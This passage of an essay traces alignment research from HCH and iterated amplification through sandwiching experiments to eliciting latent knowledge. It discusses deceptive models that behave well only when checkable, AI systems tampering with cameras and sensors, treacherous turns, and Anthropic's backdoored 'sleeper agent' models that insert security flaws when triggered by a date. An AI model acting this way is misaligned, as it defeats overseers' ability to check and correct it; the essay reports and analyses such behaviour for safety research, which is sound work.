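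A proposal can postpone choices that don't affect its case for safety, such as the number of layers in the network. The case does depend on the instructions that keep Hugh from passing on a harmful argument, the test for a faithful copy, and the definition of a catastrophe, so these can't be postponed. If they are left open, defenders can explain away any failed run, and critics can't show that the procedure fails until someone specifies it.

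Ordinary research could have filled most of the gaps in the training loop. The 2018 team filled them for puzzles, and Evans and colleagues listed those that remained. A few people could have spent a year picking a set of questions, writing instructions and training a model, although with the language models of 2019 it would probably have done badly. But no engineer could have run the safety checks, however carefully someone had written them up, because they required transparency tools that nobody had invented.

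### A formal goal that nobody can run

A proposal can become more mathematical without getting closer to an experiment. In 2023, Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* defined an ideal human process in far more formal detail than Christiano had given for HCH. In QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval," someone stores a block of data on a computer as a "question," and an "answer" appears later. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

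Their formula works roughly as follows:

1. It ranges over possible universes and gives more weight to simpler ones.
2. In each universe, it looks for simple, fast programs that can locate the stored question. It also locates two large blocks of identifying data, which might include the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia.
3. It replaces the question with the new one, follows the altered universe forward, and finds the answer by a signature attached to it.
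4. It reads the answer as a mathematical function that gives every action a score, and combines the scores from all the universes.

Several of the symbols in Leake and Persson's proposal stand for things that they assume. They believed they had filled in most of the critical details, and they did answer questions that most proposals never reach, such as how heavily to penalize a slow search program. But the proposal requires a signature that people can compute and the AI can't compute by any method. Leake and Persson suggest that people might use a quantum computer while the AI has only an ordinary one. They hadn't decided whether to average the scores or combine them by a bargaining rule. They sketched the laws of physics as a universal quantum computer whose starting state could produce our universe among others.

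The formula ranges over whole universes, so nobody can calculate its result directly, and the AI would have to make good guesses about it, as in Christiano's 2012 proposal. The AI is another symbol in the formula, defined as a program that guesses an action with a high expected score. Leake's organization, Orthogonal, treated the design of that program as a separate part of its plan. An engineer with the whole formula could check that its parts fit together, but would still have no data, no loss function and no model to train.

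## Weak models and the lack of correct answers to score against

Even if a team in 2019 had specified every detail of the training procedure and had enough money to pay everyone involved, it would still have needed a model that could do the work of one copy of Hugh. The model would have had to read a question in ordinary English, think of useful subquestions, and combine the replies, and no model could do this at the time. The team would also have needed to know whether the finished system's answers were right, but the proposals are meant for questions that people can't answer.

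### What one node has to be able to do

Splitting a question helps only if the model is good enough at the pieces. A question split into three subquestions takes four steps to answer, one for each subquestion and one to combine the replies. Assume again that any wrong step spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time then answers the whole question correctly 24% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so 81% of the time. If the model could already answer the whole question correctly half the time without splitting, then splitting lowers its accuracy unless it gets each step right at least 84% of the time, so a good method looks useless when tested on a weaker model.

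The language models of 2018 and 2019 were well below the level these proposals required on most questions. Christiano and colleagues expected that predicting how a real person breaks realistic tasks into parts might take a high-quality language model, and their experiment used number and network puzzles. When Ought trained GPT-2 to break down estimation questions, its steps rarely matched the human ones. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no published research that applied iterated amplification to natural-language tasks. At that time, Ought and OpenAI were using people in place of models.

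*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defends that choice. It compares the method to "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person operates what looks like a machine, except that everyone knows about the person. Some problems might appear only when people discuss value-laden questions in ordinary language. When OpenAI announced the paper, it warned that current machine learning "may be too weak to uncover the issue." The debate experiments supported this reasoning, since people found the obfuscated arguments problem before any model could have. But people playing the part of models have human common sense and motives, so these experiments couldn't show what training would produce.

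### GPT-3 does sums in stages

EleutherAI, an open research collective, tried decomposition on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. The team gave it arithmetic problems with nested brackets, such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. In one condition, GPT-3 had to give the answer immediately. In the other, the prompt included ten worked examples of simplifying an expression one operation at a time. Simplified this way, the expression above becomes (2 + 4 × 8) × 9, then (2 + 32) × 9, then 34 × 9, and then 306.

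A second task was closer to HCH. GPT-3 had to evaluate a function defined using several values of a simpler function, which might itself depend on a still simpler one. One call to the model listed the values needed, other calls computed them, and another combined them.

| Depth | Brackets, immediate answer | Brackets, in stages | Functions, immediate answer | Functions, split up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
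| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Decomposition helped at every depth. On the bracket problems, it multiplied accuracy by about four at depth 1 and by almost eleven at depth 3. The team also padded the immediate-answer prompts with blank spaces, which gave GPT-3 as much computation as it had when it wrote out the stages. The padding lowered accuracy slightly, so the gain came from the intermediate results, not the extra computation.

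Even so, GPT-3 got most of the deeper problems wrong, partly because it had to copy out the rest of the expression at each stage, which made the stages harder as the problems grew. At depth 3, 46% of its responses were malformed, mostly because of mismatched brackets, compared with 4.5% at depth 1. A copy of Hugh at the bottom of a tree, by contrast, is supposed to see a small question however large the tree is. The function task came closer to this but needed many more correct steps. EleutherAI's published sample prompt for that task also contains mistakes, such as working out 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38, so GPT-3 might have done better with a more accurate prompt.

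Decomposition didn't help GPT-3 solve word problems. Each problem had five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time, and GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% whether or not its examples included worked solutions. A single step could require it to realize that distance is speed multiplied by time, and the worked solutions often skipped such steps. This result is weak evidence for or against factored cognition, because GPT-3 couldn't do the individual steps.

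### Summaries of whole novels

OpenAI got much further with ordinary language. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly fiction, that averaged over 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so the team divided the task:

1. A program cut the book into short sections.
2. The model summarized each section, with its summaries of earlier sections as background.
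3. The program joined a batch of these summaries, typically ten to thirteen, and the model summarized the batch.
4. The process repeated until one summary remained.

People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the team trained it to produce the kind these people preferred. Someone judging a summary near the top of the tree read only the summaries just below it. Wu and colleagues estimated that using people who had read the whole book would have cost more than fifty times as much per example.

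The test used forty popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average and often read like lists of events.

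Some mistakes came from splitting up the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried about mystery novels, in which a detail matters only because of something revealed much later, and about feelings that build up through hints too small to appear in any chapter summary. Ought had already had the same difficulty with film reviews in which no single sentence conveyed the verdict.

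The people giving feedback often couldn't catch such errors, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Once a lower-level summary had turned the dance into a proposal, a summary that repeated the proposal would look faithful. Ratings for whole books were lower than for any of the separate tasks.

Training on the upper levels also disappointed the team. A model trained only on the first batch of sections and the summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that errors accumulated up the tree. They also noted that each model was trained on input summaries written by a different model, so it was unfamiliar with its own summaries as input. They left a thorough investigation for later.

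Christiano helped manage this project, and Wu and colleagues describe the method as a specific form of iterated amplification. But as in the 2018 puzzles, a program rather than a person did the splitting, in this case of the books. The team also skipped distillation into a single model that summarizes a whole book in one step, since that model would have needed to take in far more text at once, so the finished system ran the whole tree for every book. The experiment did show that people can usefully train a system on a long task while looking at one small part at a time.

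### Why a harder task has no answer key

Wu and colleagues could score their summaries because reading a novel is slow but not difficult. Many of the questions that motivated the proposals are difficult. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of judging whether an injury was medical malpractice, which takes knowledge of both medicine and law. A panel of specialists could settle that question, but the article adds that, once AI is advanced enough, some questions may require deeper expertise than any person has.

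A developer can train directly on questions with known answers, so amplification is needed only for questions without them, where nobody can score the result. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, still lists this among the basic problems of such methods. It also raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system trained this way appears to misbehave. The overseer can't tell whether the system has gone wrong or has accounted for something they missed. In the drug trial, for example, an overseer who thinks the missing patients don't matter would mark the tree's careful answer as a mistake.

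### Cotra's proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested creating an answer key and hiding it from the people who supervise the model. The essay starts with the example of health advice. GPT-3 was trained on far more medical writing than the average Reddit user has read, but when someone described their symptoms, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice and know that they had.

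Cotra's proposed method, sandwiching, uses a model that is better at a task than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less capable group trains or questions the model without help from the experts, who then judge how well the group did. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, or people who speak only English might supervise translation into French with only a dictionary. The less capable group can use other models as assistants, ask for simpler explanations, or split the problem among many people as in HCH.

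Correct answers exist, but the supervisors are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert. Experimenters can therefore find out whether a method works before anyone has to depend on it.

According to Cotra, nobody had done this earlier because researchers had no models until about 2019 that could outperform people at tasks without a simple score, and most alignment research agendas took shape before then. Cotra thought sandwiching could test proposals such as iterated amplification, but advised against organizing the new research around Christiano's ideas. Few people understood them well enough to design a good experiment, funders would struggle to judge the results, and the whole plan might look different within a year or two.

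Ought's film study had already used much the same arrangement, and OpenAI's physics debates also had an answer key. So the lack of correct answers had never ruled out small tests of whether limited people can reach sound judgments. But neither study had a model with useful knowledge of its own.

### The first sandwiching test

The AI company Anthropic ran the first experiment to follow Cotra's proposal. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people a chat assistant that was knowledgeable but often wrong. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialized subjects. The other was QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, though a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

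Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
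| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

(The combined votes gave more weight to confident answers. The expert figure for QuALITY comes from people without a time limit.)

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the combined MMLU score is about eight percentage points, so the lead over the model's best score is probably real. The participants still fell short of the experts, although when their votes were combined, the assistant closed half of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU and about four-fifths of it on QuALITY.

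Participants worked out their own ways of handling an unreliable assistant, and some resembled what Hugh does. They asked it for definitions and separate facts before asking about the whole question. They tested each answer choice as a true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between so that one reply couldn't influence the next. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. They learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

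Bowman and colleagues relaxed Cotra's design, which was reasonable for a first attempt. They used existing answer keys instead of bringing in experts, and participants could talk to the model but not train it. They also left out two of the ten participants, who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help and so knew too much to play the non-experts.

A more serious departure was that participants saw the correct answer after each question. This hardly improved their scores, which rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it showed them which strategies worked, and people supervising a model more capable than any expert would have to discover that without seeing correct answers.

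Those supervisors could rely only on their own confidence, and the results on confidence were less encouraging. On MMLU, the assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to question it.

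### Questions beyond every expert

Even if a later method brought non-experts up to expert level, somebody would have to decide how far to trust it on questions no expert can answer. Cotra thought that a method that worked in several fields, and for people of several levels of ability, would probably keep working when the model became slightly better than the best expert. That is plausible for a small gap but less convincing as the gap grows, because a sandwiching test can't include questions that no expert can answer.

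When experts write the answer key, a system near the top of the scale can also score higher by imitating them than by surpassing them. If the experts are wrong about 10% of the questions, a system that gets everything right scores at most 90%, while a system that gives the experts' answers, mistakes included, scores 100%.

Cotra suggested two ways to go further with a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. One is to give the best available assistance to both analysts and ordinary people, have each group train a model, and compare the two models. If the method makes individual expertise unnecessary, the models should behave alike. But they would also behave alike if both groups had believed the same persuasive mistake.

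One way to evaluate a model that predicts stocks is to wait a year and compare it with a model trained on which stocks actually went up. This works for forecasts because the correct answers eventually become known, but it can't show what would have happened under an economic policy that nobody adopted. Cotra also considered it scary to depend on outcomes when training much more capable systems, because they might learn to tamper with the cameras and sensors that record those outcomes.

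HCH was supposed to answer questions about what would be good as well as questions of fact. Wu and colleagues wrote that people can decide fairly easily what makes a good summary, but good behavior is harder to define on tasks where people disagree about it. Sandwiching needs a group whose judgment everyone else accepts as the standard. Programmers can fill that role for code, but it is much less clear who could fill it for Hugh's enlightened judgment.

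### A model that knows when nobody can check

Every sandwiching test uses questions whose answers somebody can check. A deceptive model could behave well on those and misbehave only on questions that no expert can answer, just as it could use the date to decide when to misbehave. Random spot checks wouldn't catch it, because nobody can check its answers to those questions. To recognize them, the model needs only a rough estimate of what experts know, which a model capable enough to outperform them would probably have.

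Cotra discussed a version of this problem, called the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training because it knows people are watching, then causes harm once they stop. Cotra acknowledged that the proposed projects weren't designed to find or correct such behavior, but expected smaller and clumsier cases to appear first, which researchers could study. This hope is reasonable if models try to deceive people before they are good at it, though it helps less if the early attempts are too rare to notice.

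Bowman and colleagues suggested making the test harder by combining it with debate. A debater assigned to the wrong answer has to mislead the judge, so even a well-behaved model becomes a difficult opponent. The combined test can measure how well people resist deliberate deception, but because the experimenter still decides when the model deceives, it doesn't show whether a model would choose to deceive when nobody could find out.

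Finding out what a model knows takes transparency tools, as Hubinger's safety checks did. Cotra proposed starting with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, and building tools that let professional players learn new ideas from its network. Players could then check what the tools found by trying the ideas in games. Analysts might later use similar tools on a stock-picking model. But a Go program has no reason to hide what it knows, so success there wouldn't show that the tools work on a model that has such a reason.

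## Why the authors moved to eliciting latent knowledge and other work

By the end of 2021, several of the people behind the idealized proposals had turned to other problems. Christiano was looking for ways to make a model report what it knows, and Ought was building a research assistant. Hubinger later began training misaligned models on purpose to study them. Christiano had spent years collecting reasons why amplification might fail, and had even offered money for them, so finding it unworkable may not fully explain his move.

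### A prize for finding problems

In 2018, Christiano offered a prize for criticisms of iterated amplification. He was looking for problems that no variation of the method could avoid. A reader pointed out that such a criticism would have to rule out every possible fix for a problem that nobody had defined precisely. Christiano replied that an informal argument would be enough. He doubted that a mathematical proof alone would convince people, because they could dispute how it formalized the problem.

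One entrant criticized his plan to split questions into tiny pieces to protect the tree from misleading messages. The entrant argued that any tree able to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, as many simple systems can by accident. An attacker could then write a question that the whole tree runs like a computer program, even though nobody in it sees anything wrong with their own piece. Limiting what each person sees might even make such an attack harder to notice.

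Another critic said that alignment matters most when an AI is very capable and the world has become strange, and that nobody can test even the first round of training under those conditions. Christiano accepted that a model learns habits suited to the situations in its training. He hoped it would at least stay corrigible, meaning that it would keep letting people correct it, but he wasn't sure.

A reader thought an experiment could settle part of this. Christiano regarded AlphaZero as a special case of amplification, and AlphaZero's training converges well. But in Go, fixed rules determine the winner without the program's help. The reader suggested using a judge that sees only part of the board, relies on the program for help, and sometimes gets the result wrong, then checking whether training still works. On a small board, this test would have been practical in 2018, and it didn't require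 a model that could read English.

The longest-lasting criticism concerned skills that people can't explain. A translator knows that a phrase sounds wrong without knowing why. If Hugh splits a sentence among copies who each see one word, none of them can judge how it sounds. A copy who sees the whole sentence can, but this brings back the risk of manipulation that the small pieces were supposed to prevent. A participant concluded that amplification could be safe or could match the best systems, but not both. Another entrant argued similarly that people can't split up the process of creative insight because they don't know how they come up with new ideas.

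Christiano replied that he wanted a safe counterpart to reinforcement learning, not a copy of human skill. A system that learns by trial and error doesn't start with a translator's feel for language either. He argued that if such a system can become creative by searching and then learning from what it finds, amplification can too. He thought the hard part was searching without also producing something harmful. His reply deals with skills people already have but leaves open what happens when a model learns something nobody knows.

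### Knowledge that no tree of people produces

Christiano took up that problem in 2020. Someone who trains a model to predict what Alice will say next can check each prediction against what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" Christiano called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things people can check would also report it correctly. All other information is inaccessible. For example, whether an intruder controls a computer may be inaccessible even though anyone can read what its screen shows.

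He later explained to Filan, who hosts AXRP, why splitting up questions doesn't solve this. The question of how tall the Eiffel Tower is doesn't break down into easier ones. Somebody has to go and look, or read what others found. People could divide up the work of going through everything the model saw in training. But in iterated amplification, each piece has to be something the trained model can also do, and a model that has memorized the tower's height may not be able to find it out.

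The tower's height is at least easy to look up. Suppose a model has trained on ten million patient records and predicts heart attacks from thousands of faint patterns that no doctor has described. Hugh's copies won't find those patterns however finely they split a question about one patient, because the patterns are in the records, not in the question.

The obvious remedy is to train the model to explain what it has learned. Christiano compared three models that such training might produce:

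- M answers only questions that people can check, such as what Alice will say.
- M* uses everything M knows to explain what Alice is thinking.
- BAD gives whatever answer will most satisfy the people training it.

Training can rule out M, which has no way to put together a believable account of Alice's thoughts. Ruling out BAD is much harder. People can check what will satisfy the trainers, so M can already predict it, and BAD only has to replace one question with another. M* needs new machinery to put M's internal picture into words. If the trainers also test whether the answers are consistent, a model that understands the tests can pass them without being honest. Christiano saw one possible advantage for M*, because BAD does extra work by figuring out the truth and then deciding what to say, but he didn't know how to exploit this without giving up too much performance.

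People could refuse to use knowledge they can't check, but he expected them to fall behind if they did. He imagined a company that bases every decision on figures it can easily measure. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, so its code would become unmaintainable, its customers would lose patience, and it would get into trouble with regulators. Meanwhile, an AI system whose goal happened to be easy to specify could use all its knowledge to pursue it.

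Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because the tree would eventually need knowledge that it never produces and that distillation therefore can't pass on. He still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic about it, he said no. He was trying to identify the hardest cases, and he expected every other approach to have trouble with them too.

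### A manual that training writes

A month later, in *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020), Christiano proposed a way for people to use what a model learns from data. He considered a set D of past questions with known answers and a set D* of new questions. The usual approach is to train a neural network on D and apply it to D*. How the network generalizes to D* then depends on technical details of training, such as a preference for small weights, and not on what a sensible person would conclude from the same data.

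For instance, a network might learn that patients examined on a certain scanner have more heart attacks. A person would guess that the scanner is in the emergency ward and would ignore the pattern at another hospital. But a person, unlike the network, can't read ten million records.

Christiano's method, which he later called imitative generalization, has training produce a manual for the person, written Z. It works roughly as follows:

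1. The software proposes a manual.
2. A person who takes the manual as true predicts the answers in D.
3. The manual gets a score for how well those predictions match the known answers and for how plausible the person would have found it beforehand.
4. The software changes the manual to raise the score, and repeats the process.
5. With the best manual in hand, the person answers a random sample of questions from D*, and a model learns to imitate those answers.

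In symbols, the search looks for the Z that maximizes

log P<sub>H</sub>(Z) + Σ log P<sub>H</sub>(y | x, Z),

where P<sub>H</sub> is the person's judgment of probability and the sum runs over every question x and answer y in D. The first term counts against the claim that scanners cause heart attacks. The second rewards a manual for real patterns that help people predict.

The final model trains on questions from the same set it will have to answer, so it never has to guess how old lessons apply to new situations. The person does that, using the manual. But Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, pointed out that the model could still give a rare catastrophic answer. If it trained on N answers and then gave 10N more, each with a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer and a 63% chance of giving at least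 one in use. Christiano agreed that the method only controls average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy, such as adversarial training. He thought it was still progress, because without the manual people couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

He had more serious doubts about the size of the manual. A competitive manual has to contain about as much as the network learned, so it would probably be as large as the network. In the discussion under the post, he called this "really hard" and said that it might only restate the original problem. He was blunter in the interview with Filan: "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text." Searching over a text containing a billion numbers is much harder than adjusting a billion weights. Even with such a text, a person might know where every atom is but be unable to tell where the people are.

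### Failure stories in place of experiments

In 2021, Christiano described the process he had been using to reach these conclusions. He thinks of a training method that might produce safe AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a model that deceives people and resists correction. If he can, he revises the training method or looks for another. He also rejects a training method if the resulting system would be too slow or too weak to compete with unsafe ones. He would run an experiment only once he had a precise training method and could no longer think of a story in which it failed.

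His first example was training on human feedback. A model predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the highest-rated plan. But if the system can take control of the cameras, it can show people something better than any future it could really bring about.

Amplification should help here by giving people assistants that point out what the cameras miss. In the scenario where it fails, the predictor has learned how the world works from an enormous amount of video, and no assistant can retrace that learning. People then have to choose between ignoring the predictor, which makes them uncompetitive, and relying on it without knowing when it expects the cameras to be wrong.

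Showing how imitative generalization could fail took a stranger story. In it, the predictor simulates the world atom by atom and reads the camera footage off the simulation. A manual that describes the atoms is enough to predict the footage. Adding a chapter on which atoms make up a person would make the manual longer and less plausible without improving any prediction, so the search leaves it out. Christiano then noticed that this story contradicts itself, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains that computer. But the same problem arose in a milder version, in which the predictor describes the world in simpler or more alien terms than people do, and he could find no contradiction in that one.

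Anyone can work out a story like these in a few days without paying anyone, whereas nobody could afford to hire a deep tree of people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI in early 2021, says it can rule out most algorithms without implementing them. It acknowledges that it may miss methods that work because of how real networks happen to be structured.

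Rohin Shah found it unclear which stories of failure should count. He could always say that a model learned a rule that worked in every situation its designers considered and failed in one they hadn't. That story applies to any training method, so it can't help choose between methods. Christiano replied that he wanted a description of how something bad happens, detailed enough that someone could find a mistake in it. Shah also asked how Christiano knew when a story was convincing enough to justify going back to designing algorithms. Christiano said he set a low bar and treated a story as plausible until somebody showed it wasn't.

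Shah thought that Christiano was better than he was at judging which stories were useful, and would therefore get more out of the method. This reliance on personal judgment is a weakness in a method meant to replace experiments, because two people can compare results from the same experiment but may never agree on whether a story is plausible. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* notes that published accounts of the method give little guidance beyond proposing solutions and finding counterexamples, and tries to fill in the steps.

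Still, Christiano was looking for a method that would work whatever networks turn out to learn, and one consistent story of how a method could fail is enough to show that it doesn't meet that standard. Experiments can't show that a method meets it, however many succeed. But a story of failure doesn't show how often the failure would happen. A story about atoms gives no reason to think that amplification would have done badly on malpractice cases with the models of 2021, so it couldn't replace the experiments that would have tested this.

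Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives every plausible story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted others to do experiments at the same time.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first major report, illustrates the problem of inaccessible information with a single example. An AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many moving parts that its owner can't follow the AI's plans, but they can watch the diamond through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the camera would show after each possible plan. The AI then carries out the plan whose predicted footage people like best.

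Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and leave a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks the same in all of these cases. But to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to add a second part, the reporter, that has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

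People can train the reporter on simple cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated to follow. The report describes two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's latent knowledge into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage.

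| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after secretly tampering with the camera | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, because people can't reliably label the third. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score, and nothing in the data favors the honest one. Labeling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage. If people label 10,000 videos and get 100 wrong, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,900.

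To make this precise, the report assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and that people reason with a different one. The predictor might track what is at every point (x, y, z) in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault," "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country." The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and picks the description that fits. The human simulator takes only the plan and the footage from the predictor's network and simulates how the person would reason about them.

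Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are much messier than this. They argue that a training method shouldn't fail just because a predictor reasons this way, and they doubt that messiness would make honesty easier to train. They also object to adding cameras until tampering becomes too difficult. This may stop working as plans become more sophisticated, and they think it is dangerous to rely on sensors while a powerful system searches for plans that fool the sensors.

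The report presents its argument as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a case where that training might produce the human simulator. The builder then tries something else, such as collecting more varied data or rewarding simple reporters. Christiano told Filan that speed, simplicity and consistency all seemed insufficient as requirements. He was instead looking at why a reporter passes a consistency test. If it links barking to dogs because a single weight in the network connects them, that is better evidence of an honest translation than a complicated coincidence would be. He had no version of this approach that worked in every case he could think of.

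The breaker usually wins in the report, and neither player trains a model. Christiano and colleagues expected to need experiments eventually, but they first wanted a method that worked on paper in simple cases. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress or understand why the problem was hard.

### Christiano's own account of the change

In 2021, Christiano said that he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and was returning to it for a variety of reasons. He said these did not include discovering that the algorithms weren't ready, and he rejected the account that he had found amplification couldn't reach some kinds of knowledge, given up on it, and gone back to theory.

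Events before 2021 mostly support him. Christiano thought he had always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail, except perhaps while writing one early post about it. Until mid-2017, he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He then spent more than three years on applied work, although for most of that time he knew how the method could fail.

In 2023, he said that at OpenAI he had wanted to start with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behavior and the model learns to earn higher ratings. More elaborate methods, including amplification and debate, depend on the same techniques. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought learning from expensive human judgments was impractical, so few of them were interested in what might go wrong with it later.

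Christiano planned to have this working with language models in the first half of 2018, and to build a first version of amplification with them by about the end of that year. A 2017 attempt used an older kind of language model and didn't look promising enough to continue. The team also had to build much of its own software for training large models, and it finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano later said that both target dates had been too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. When he left in early 2021, the team had only begun to study tasks that people split up with the help of models, such as summarizing novels.

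He had intended to run experiments on amplification, and the groundwork took most of his time at OpenAI. This counts against the view that he, as its inventor, considered experiments unnecessary. His account is convenient for him, since few people like to say they spent years on a method that didn't work. But he had already argued in 2020, while still running the team, that amplification probably wouldn't be enough but was still the best thing to scale up.

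The failure stories seem to explain what Christiano worked on after returning to theory better than they explain why he returned. When Shah asked what had changed, Christiano said there was no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new one. He may well have seen ELK as the missing piece of amplification, but the effect on experiments was the same as if he had abandoned the method. He understood amplification better than anyone, and he told Filan that he had gone from mostly writing code to staring at whiteboards.

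He didn't expect everyone to follow him. He told Filan that existing methods might be good enough to align powerful systems if a careful team applied them well, in which case he should be helping to put them into practice. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the ELK report with him, later said that she expected the great majority of technical work on AI takeover risk to be empirical. She was skeptical of most theoretical alignment work but made an exception for ARC's, and she disclosed a conflict of interest.

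### Ought and Hubinger

Ought kept the idea of splitting up hard questions but used it for a different purpose. In the interview with Filan, Christiano, who was on Ought's board, described its work as turning large language models into useful tools. Ought's founders argued in 2022 that developers should build AI systems from steps that people can understand, and supervise those steps, instead of training a system only on its results. Elicit was their attempt to do this for research, with separate steps such as finding papers and extracting their results. Models now did the work that Ought had once paid people to do, but Elicit had to help with questions its users already had, which gave Ought no particular reason to find out how deep a tree of subquestions can go.

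Hubinger turned to experiments on deceptive models, which his safety checks had been meant to catch. At Anthropic, he led a study, published in January 2024, in which researchers deliberately built such models. One of them wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training on inputs that provoked the bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, making the behavior harder to find.

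In 2019, Hubinger could only reason about deceptive models, but five years later he could train one and measure whether a remedy worked. Because his team had trained the model to be deceptive, the study doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce deception. But it did provide a model known to be unsafe on which to test safety checks, which the earlier proposals had lacked.

### Whether latent knowledge was easier to test

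ELK is easier to test than HCH because an experimenter needs one model and some questions with known answers, and doesn't have to pay a tree of people. Experiments began within about a year of the report, and researchers outside ARC ran most of them.

In December 2022, Collin Burns and three coauthors published a method for looking for truth inside a language model without labels. They gave the model pairs of contradictory statements and looked for a pattern in its internal activity that marked one as true and the other as false. The method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. It also kept working when they prompted the model to give wrong answers.

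This is close to a consistency test, and it has the weakness that Christiano expected of such tests. A team at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that many patterns other than truth pass it. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method could detect that opinion instead. If an experimenter found a pattern for "what a person would believe", that pattern would be the human simulator.

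Alex Mallen and colleagues tested the difference more directly that year. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. They also trained simple probes to read an answer from a model's internal activity, using only questions without Bob. On questions with Bob, the best probe recovered 89% of the performance lost to the model's errors. It recovered 75% when those questions were also harder than its training questions. The models evidently still represented the right answer when they gave a wrong one, and a probe trained on easy questions could often find the right answer.

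In the same year, researchers at Redwood Research made four sets of text problems that were even closer to the vault, including one about guarding a diamond. In each set, several measurements can all look good either because things went well or because someone tampered with them. Their methods for detecting tampering beat simple baselines on most of the problems but fell short of the best possible performance.

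By 2025, researchers were testing models that concealed something. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using its internal activity, behavior and training data, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Another group trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it, and found that writing the first words of a model's reply for it was often enough to make it reveal the secret.

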